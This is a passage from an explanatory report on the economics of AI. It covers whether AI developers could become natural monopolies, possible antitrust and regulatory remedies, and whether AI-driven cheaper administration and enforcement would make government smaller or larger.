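In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) made the more limited prediction that a few companies would provide the most capable models while many others competed to provide slightly less capable ones. They still considered the risk of market concentration unprecedented, because a technology with so many uses could eventually have the whole economy as its market.

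Monopoly could also make job losses more painful. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) quotes the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, who warn that market power in AI does a "double harm" by lowering displaced workers' wages and raising the price of AI. A monopoly could therefore increase demand both for regulation and for government support for displaced workers.

Narechania and Sitaraman want the government to act now because, they argue, harm is already happening and a company with a secure monopoly would fight regulation harder than today's companies can. Their options include regulating AI companies' prices and products, financing competitors, and giving users a share of the profits.

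### Goldstein and Salib's reply

In their Minnesota Law Review essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject both the forecast and the demand for immediate action. They argue that training costs are small compared with the market. By their rough figures, GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion to train, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion a year running its models and expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025.

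Followers can also train a similar model much more cheaply if they are willing to wait. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, matching the $10 billion model in the example would cost $5 billion after eight months and $1.25 billion after two years. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, and the model far outperformed GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible, but other companies can now copy the method. Goldstein and Salib argue that the railroads would not have been much of a monopoly problem if the cost of laying track had fallen this fast.

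AI could still be a natural monopoly even as costs fall, because one firm with one model could serve everyone more cheaply than five firms with a model each. But falling costs shrink the waste from duplication, so competition needs to bring only a small benefit to outweigh that waste.

Goldstein and Salib point out that developers now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces the approaches that worked. Progress depends on engineers designing good problems, so having more users helps an AI developer much less than it helps a social network. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could become important again if models have to learn physical jobs, such as an electrician's, by guiding people through them.

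Their argument is weaker if AI takes over AI research. A company whose models did most of its research could use each lead to build the next model faster. Followers would then fall further behind, however cheap it became to copy old models. The gap between leaders and followers is therefore better evidence of how concentrated the industry is than the cost of any one training run.

Even if AI did become a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib think the best response might be "nothing, at least for now". They rely on work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, showing that firms innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working but can still profit from success for a while, as they can with a patent. Goldstein and Salib do want governments to regulate AI's dangers, such as helping people make biological weapons, but they don't think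 monopoly law is the right tool for that.

### Models

The best evidence of competition is how often the lead changes among AI models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks them on its Intelligence Index. Early in 2026, OpenAI led with 50 points, ahead of Anthropic with 49 and Google with 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Google then took first place with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic took the lead in June, OpenAI tied it in September, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google first again on October 28. Three weeks later Anthropic led again, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

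The lead therefore changed hands at least four times in a year, but always among the same three companies. Other companies have come close. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six companies with a model above 50 points in July, up from two in early June. The four new ones were Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z AI.

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are also close behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. The gap is wider in some areas, such as cyberattack skills, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. So far, a leading developer has had only a few months to charge high prices before users can get something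 similar for free.

Prices have moved in both directions. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 in 2025 and then $1.25 for GPT-5. In September 2026 it charged $10 again for GPT-6 Astra, up from $4 for its previous flagship, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). But Astra matched Anthropic's best model at about 40% of the cost per task, partly because it used fewer tokens, so the increase is not clear evidence of market power. Prices for models just below the top have fallen quickly. In July OpenAI released a model that scored one point less than the leader and cost $1.04 per task, compared with the leader's $2.75.

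This evidence fits Vipra and Korinek's prediction of a few leaders with many competitors close behind. It gives little support to treating models as a utility. But having so many close competitors makes safety rules harder to enforce, because a regulator that supervised only the top three companies would miss competitors' models that could do the same things a few months later.

### Chips and data centers

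Competition between models depends on chips and computing power, and few companies supply them. Nvidia dominates AI chips, and many developers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, which makes it hard to switch. Goldstein and Salib agree that chips look much more concentrated than models. They add that a company with a monopoly at another layer of the industry could capture the profits that model developers lose to competition. But Google's own chips already compete with Nvidia's, and AMD and Intel are trying to catch up.

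Nvidia is also trying to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. The price is roughly 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of about $150 million. Bologa reports that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would tie developers to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia says the site will stay open to every chipmaker.

Data centers are expensive to build. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $51.4 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026). That was about $9 billion more than its operations could fund. A new developer can avoid most of this expense by renting computers, but the company renting them out often sells competing models. Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud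 company could give its own AI products cheaper or better access to computing power.

Cloud leaders have also been harder to displace than model developers. The European Commission found that Amazon and Microsoft run the EU's largest cloud services and have held leading positions for nearly two decades, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026).

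### Applications

Applications are the products that people use, from general chatbots to software for lawyers. New ones appear constantly, and most need little capital because their makers can rent a model. But use of general chatbots is becoming more concentrated. The combined share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rose from around 85% in 2025 to about 91% in 2026, according to *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, an analysis by the consultancy Fideres.

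Three companies that share 91% of a market do not have a monopoly, and they may have grown because their products are good. The risk is that people will stay with a chatbot that knows their history and connects to their email, even after a better one appears. Companies that control phones and office software could also make their own assistants the default. The market for applications could therefore become concentrated even if the models behind them remained interchangeable.

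### Remedies, from the smallest expansion of the state to the largest

Antitrust enforcement requires the least new government power. American law allows a company to gain a monopoly by making the best product, but the Sherman Act forbids it to gain or keep one by shutting out rivals unless the benefit to consumers justifies the harm. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* focuses on companies that use their power in an established market to take over an AI market, which is the danger Slater describes. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), from the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that existing antitrust law is flexible enough to deal with such conduct and that regulating in advance would slow innovation.

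Antitrust authorities can also block mergers, where acting early matters more. Governments can wait to see whether model developers keep competing, but it is much easier to stop Nvidia from buying Hugging Face than to separate the companies years later. The EU normally wouldn't review that purchase, because it requires at least two of the merging companies to each have more than €250 million in EU revenue, and Hugging Face's revenue is well below that.

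Antitrust works badly against a true natural monopoly. Splitting the single firm in the example into two would raise costs from $110 to $120 per user, and one might eventually drive out the other.

Antitrust law can also conflict with safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that customers sued the four companies in September 2026, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development and so reducing the value of subscriptions. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A joint slowdown might reduce the danger, but it might also protect the leading companies from competition. If Congress granted the exemption,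 some public body would have to judge which of these the slowdown was doing.

Access rules go further, because they govern how a dominant company treats customers and rivals even if it has broken no law. On December 8, 2026, the European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as "gatekeepers", the first cloud services to fall under the EU's Digital Markets Act (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The companies have six months to comply. They must make it easier for customers to move their data and switch between software services, or face fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue (Kirkwood, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, 2026). These rules suit the problem, since the difficulty of switching is a large part of why cloud customers stay with their provider.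 The Commission is still investigating how well the act works for cloud services.

Rate regulation would make government a permanent participant in the business. A commission would calculate what it cost to train and run a model, add a fair profit and set the price. This can work for water, which changes little from decade to decade. For AI, even choosing what to regulate would be difficult. If a commission had capped the price of OpenAI's flagship at GPT-5's $1.25 per million input tokens, it would have ruled out Astra, which was priced at $10 but did the same work as its main rival for less than half the cost. Goldstein and Salib object that a regulator would also have to decide which improvements were worth paying for, when even leading researchers disagree about what will work.

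Rate regulation can also outlast the monopoly that justified it. Trucks began to take business from American railroads in the 1920s. The federal government responded by regulating trucking too, which created the barriers to new trucking companies that Stigler later documented.

Of the four remedies, public ownership, whether through shares or a government-built model, expands the state most and is the only one that could noticeably increase government spending. Goldstein and Salib doubt that more public money would add much competition to an industry that already has abundant private investment, though they would support a state-run laboratory with a goal companies are unlikely to pursue.

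### What a lasting monopoly would look like

A widening gap between the leading AI developer and its rivals would be much stronger evidence of a lasting monopoly than one year of high profits. A developer that has just made a breakthrough should earn a lot for a while, even if rivals soon catch up. But if open-weight models and rival companies fell two years behind the leader, instead of a few months, the leader could charge monopoly prices for most of that time.

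Competition should keep pushing down the price of AI as capable as the best model of a year earlier. If that price stopped falling while computing costs continued to drop, sellers would probably have gained market power.

At the other layers, regulators could check whether new developers can buy chips and computing power on the same terms as the cloud companies' own AI teams, and whether users leave a chatbot when a rival becomes clearly better or cheaper.

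Public rankings might miss the most serious kind of monopoly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October while only selected users had access to it. A developer with a large lead might not sell its best model at all, and instead use it to enter other industries or speed up its own research. The models on sale would still look closely matched, so regulators would need to know about the models developers were keeping for themselves.

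## Whether cheaper administration makes government smaller or larger

Governments need staff to administer taxes, benefits and regulations, and AI could do much of that work for less. Software can read a benefit claim, check a tax return or monitor camera footage. If these tasks cost less, government might spend less on them, or it might do many more of them.

### When each case costs less

The effect on spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, which here is the percentage by which the number of cases rises when the cost of handling one falls by 1%. This differs from the income elasticity that economists use to test Wagner's law. If the cost of a case falls to a fraction *k* of its old level and the elasticity is *e*, the number of cases is multiplied by *k*⁻ᵉ and total spending by *k*¹⁻ᵉ.

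| Elasticity (*e*) | Cases if cost halves | Spending if cost halves | Spending if cost falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | Down 50% | Down 90% |
| 0.5 | Up 41% | Down 29% | Down 68% |
| 1 | Double | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | Nearly triple | Up 41% | More than triples |

Halving the cost of registering a birth should halve total spending on registration, because the number of births won't change. The number of audits and inspections would probably grow much more as they get cheaper, because agencies check only a small fraction of the tax returns and workplaces they could. If legislators leave an agency's budget unchanged when its cost per case halves, the agency will handle twice as many cases, as if the elasticity of demand were exactly 1.

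Cheaper casework can also change how much a program pays out. Suppose a million people receive a benefit of $10,000 a year, and deciding each person's claim costs $500 a year. Halving that cost would save $250 million. But if an easier application brought in 25,000 more people who qualified, their benefits would cost $250 million and cancel the saving. If software found 25,000 recipients who did not qualify, the saving would double. In a program like this, AI's effect on who gets paid matters more than its effect on administrative costs.

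### The optimistic case

Zoltan Istvan, a writer who has run for office, argues in *AI can stop government from growing, and that's a good thing* (The Hill) that AI may "finally curtail" the growth of American government by replacing public employees. He cites a figure of 19.2 million public employees and expects the appeal of cheaper labor to outweigh politicians' wish to protect jobs.

Istvan also thinks the United States will probably need a basic income, which he would fund from unused federal land. The payments would exceed the savings from automation. Even if every public employee cost $100,000 a year and AI replaced them all for free, government would save $1.9 trillion a year, while a basic income of $15,000 per person would cost $5.1 trillion.

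*Governing in the Age of AI* (Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Tony Blair Institute and the AI company Faculty, makes a more detailed case about Britain. It estimates that AI could bring productivity gains worth £40 billion a year after costs. That is about 3% of British public spending.

The £40 billion is a projection, and much of it might never reach the Treasury. Most of the report's examples use the time saved to provide better services, such as relieving crowded hospitals, sparing teachers evening work and clearing a backlog of disability claims within ten months. One exception is a plan to cut the cost of public consultations by 80%, which would save £65 million a year. Weiss and Lindop (2025), in *Leviathan meets the singularity*, also want government to aim for better results, such as shorter waiting lists, because making today's services cheaper could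 miss larger gains.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues also describe a precedent for larger government. They credit typewriters, telegraphs and railways with helping to make the British welfare state possible, and they note that the state's tasks grew along with its capacity. Cowen makes a similar argument about large governments in general.

Early trials found modest time savings. In June 2025 the British government published a trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant. They estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average, or about 6% of their working time. Two months later, the Department for Business and Trade published its own evaluation. Its staff also reported saving time, but the department found no evidence that they had become more productive.

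Both trials took place in late 2024 with an assistant much weaker than today's AI agents, so they are a poor guide to how much time AI could save now. Saved time lowers spending only if a department then employs fewer people. At 26 minutes each, 17 civil servants would save about one person's working day.

### Fewer staff, more spending

The United States cut its federal workforce sharply in 2025, but not because of AI. The Trump administration offered employees incentives to resign, laid others off and restricted hiring, partly through an advisory office, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that 22 large agencies lost nearly 256,000 employees between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 11% of their staff. The Department of Education lost over 45%.

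Federal spending still rose by $386 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, to a record $7.40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Inflation and a larger economy explain part of the increase, but the staff cuts hardly slowed spending growth. Fortune (2026) cites a Cato Institute estimate that cutting the workforce by 10% saves only about $40 billion a year, and reports that the government hired contractors to replace some of the people who left. The government also paid employees $9.5 billion not to work in 2025, according to ABC News' *Federal government paid employees $9.5 billion not to work in 2025* (2026).

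The table shows why the cuts made so little difference. The benefit figures come from Ready, Salazar and Verboon (2026) of the Congressional Budget Office, the interest figure from the Joint Economic Committee's *June 2026 Fiscal Update* (2026), and the pay figure from the Peter G. Peterson Foundation.

| Federal spending in 2025 | Billions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Major health programs | 1,819 | 26% |
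| Social Security | 1,575 | 22% |
| Net interest on debt | 971 | 14% |
| Pay and benefits of executive-branch civilians | 383 | 5.5% |

Dismissing every civilian employee in the executive branch would have saved the government about as much as its spending rose in fiscal 2026 alone. In the first eight months of that year, spending on Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid rose by $136 billion and net interest by $68 billion, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for May 2026* (2026). As the Cato Institute points out, most federal spending goes to benefits that only Congress can cut.

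Administrative savings would barely reduce spending on these programs. Running Social Security costs about half a percent of what it spends, so halving that cost would save around $4 billion a year, while a 1% rise in benefits would cost about $16 billion. AI also cannot lower the cost of past borrowing by making administration cheaper, because that cost is interest.

State and city governments spend a much larger share of their budgets on pay than the federal government does, however, so AI could save them proportionally more. They employ most American public workers, many as teachers, police officers or nurses. But replacing a teacher changes the service a family receives, so voters may resist it more than they would resist automating a payments office.

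### Why easier taxes can mean larger budgets

Cheaper administration could also enlarge government by making taxes easier to bear. *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government* (Becker and Mulligan, 2003) models politics as a contest between taxpayers and people who benefit from the spending. Each side lobbies until another dollar of lobbying is no longer worth it.

A tax costs people more than the money it raises, because they spend time on paperwork and change their behavior to avoid it. Economists call this extra loss a deadweight cost. Suppose each additional dollar of tax costs taxpayers $1.50 in total, and spending $1 on lobbying would cut their taxes by 70 cents. The lobbying would save them $1.05, so they would do it. If a simpler tax reduced the total cost to $1.10 per dollar raised, the same lobbying would save only 77 cents, and they would stop. People who benefit from government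 spending would then face less opposition, and taxes and spending would both rise.

More efficient spending also enlarges the budget in the model, because recipients who get more value from each dollar have more reason to lobby for more spending. AI could therefore increase the budget by making benefit programs more efficient.

Becker and Mulligan found that countries with broad taxes at fairly flat rates had larger governments between 1973 and 1990. The causation could run the other way, since a government that wants to spend half of GDP needs efficient taxes to pay for it. To test this, they looked at events that changed revenue or spending for other reasons, such as wars, oil shocks and grants from one level of government to another. They concluded that countries had not chosen these taxes because they wanted to spend more. NBER's *More Efficient Tax Systems Lead to Bigger Government*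 (1999), a summary of their work, adds that oil-producing countries tend to spend much more when the price of oil is high.

Oil is an imperfect test for AI because nobody has to pay more tax when the oil price rises. The summary's other main example is the American payroll tax, which began at 2% in the 1930s and reached about 15% after 21 increases. But the rate has stayed close to 15% since 1990, even though computers have made the tax much easier to collect. Government spending as a share of the economy has also been nearly flat in rich countries since 1980. Efficient taxes seem to allow large budgets without making them grow indefinitely.

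AI could either weaken or strengthen taxpayers' resistance to taxes. Software that fills in tax returns would save people time and make taxes less annoying, but software that catches evasion would give former evaders a new reason to fight high rates, since they would now have to pay them.

The model implies that an inefficient tax can leave taxpayers better off if it provokes them into keeping government small, which is awkward for people who want both a simple tax system and a small government. *Political and Economic Perspectives on Taxes' Excess Burdens* (Mulligan 2005) notes that many of the economists who designed efficient taxes favored small government, yet their work may have helped to fund the largest governments in the world.

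### Why cheaper rules can mean more rules

In the version of this model in Hall and Khoo's book, making regulation cheaper leads to more of it because, as Mulligan and Shleifer explain in *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation* (2005), creating a rule and an office to run it has a fixed cost. Governments therefore tend to regulate only what affects enough people to justify that cost.

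Suppose an office costs $2 million a year and enforces a rule that gives each affected person a net benefit of $100. The rule is worthwhile if it affects more than 20,000 people. If AI cut the office's cost to $200,000, the threshold would fall to 2,000. Governments would start to regulate rarer problems, and small states would regulate more like large ones. But the benefit in the model is political, so a cheaper rule might please an influential group and harm everyone else.

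Mulligan and Shleifer tested the theory by measuring the length of the laws of 37 American states. More populous states had more law, with a correlation of 0.88. A state with ten times as many people had about twice as much law. Illinois, with twice Indiana's population, had 40% more law, including a Peephole Installation Act and five times as much text on animal fighting. Large states also began licensing occupations about five years before small ones.

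Population may predict regulation for reasons other than fixed costs. Marginal Revolution's *Population predicts regulation* (2021) reports that the pattern also holds for Australian states and Canadian provinces, and suggests two alternative explanations. More populous places may have more externalities worth regulating, or the people a rule harms may find it harder to organize there. Law and McLaughlin's *Industry Size and Regulation* finds that larger industries face more state regulation, which also fits more than one explanation. If fixed costs are not the cause, making regulators cheaper would have less effect.

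Mulligan and Shleifer have some evidence about administrative costs that does not depend on population. After the Revolution, France built an administration that reached every village, which made it cheaper to add new tasks such as Napoleon's military draft. Countries with legal systems derived from French or related continental law regulate new businesses and employment more than countries with English-style law. The two groups may also differ in how much people trust the state, so this is only moderate evidence that cheaper administration makes government larger.

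Richer states did not have noticeably more law than poorer ones of the same size. Mulligan and Shleifer suggest this is because higher incomes raise both the benefits of regulation and regulators' wages, and the two effects cancel out. If AI did the regulators' work, a country could become richer without its rules becoming more expensive to run, and it might then choose to have more of them.

### Stricter enforcement without new laws

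AI could also widen the scope of government without new rules, by enforcing old ones much more completely. Suppose police catch one speeding trip in 1,000 and fine the driver $200. The fine then averages 20 cents per speeding trip, but it would be $200 if cameras caught every one. Someone who sped to and from work 200 days a year would go from paying an average of $80 a year to owing $80,000.

Most drivers would slow down, and fewer people would die on the roads. But legislators probably set the fine at $200 because they expected police to catch few speeders. To keep the average penalty the same, they would have to cut the fine to 20 cents.

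Some good laws have little effect because nobody enforces them. In 1968, four northern American states banned racial discrimination in hiring but had no commission to enforce the ban. In 1950, those four states had an average of about 1,000 Black residents, compared with about 172,000 in the northern states that could enforce their bans. Mulligan and Shleifer present this as an example of how fixed costs can discourage enforcement where few people would benefit. Cheap monitoring could make such laws work even in those places.

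Tax enforcement is the main area where better monitoring would noticeably affect the budget. The IRS estimates that Americans failed to pay $696 billion of the tax they owed on time for 2022, according to Columbia Gorge News. If AI helped collect half that amount each year, revenue would rise by about $350 billion, or 1.1% of GDP, without Congress raising tax rates. Congress could spend the money, cut rates or borrow less. The real gain would be smaller, because the IRS already collects some of the unpaid tax later and some people who owe money cannot pay.

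Most other monitoring would barely raise the spending share. Suppose an officer who costs $40 an hour can watch 20 screens. Watching 10,000 cameras around the clock would then cost about $175 million a year, which few cities would pay. At 2 cents per camera per hour, software would do it for about $1.75 million. The city would gain a power it previously could not afford, for the cost of about 35 employees at $50,000 each.

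Once a government has such a system, it can use it for other purposes cheaply, as France used its village administration for the draft. A city's speed cameras could also record who attended a protest. This is one route to the despotic Leviathan that Bullock and colleagues describe, and it would require little public money and few willing officials.

Rivalry between countries may encourage governments to build these systems. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, argues that fear of falling behind in AI is leading the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore to strengthen their ability to direct industry, raise resources, provide services and gather information. Wang relies largely on official statements and strategies, which are better evidence of what governments plan than of what they can do. Wang also chose only countries that were building up their capacity, so the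 study cannot show whether countries that felt less rivalry built less.

Legislators could limit the effect of better enforcement by lowering penalties, requiring a warning for a first offense or banning agencies from reusing data. Courts could require warrants for some kinds of monitoring. Without such changes, people could face much more government control under existing laws.
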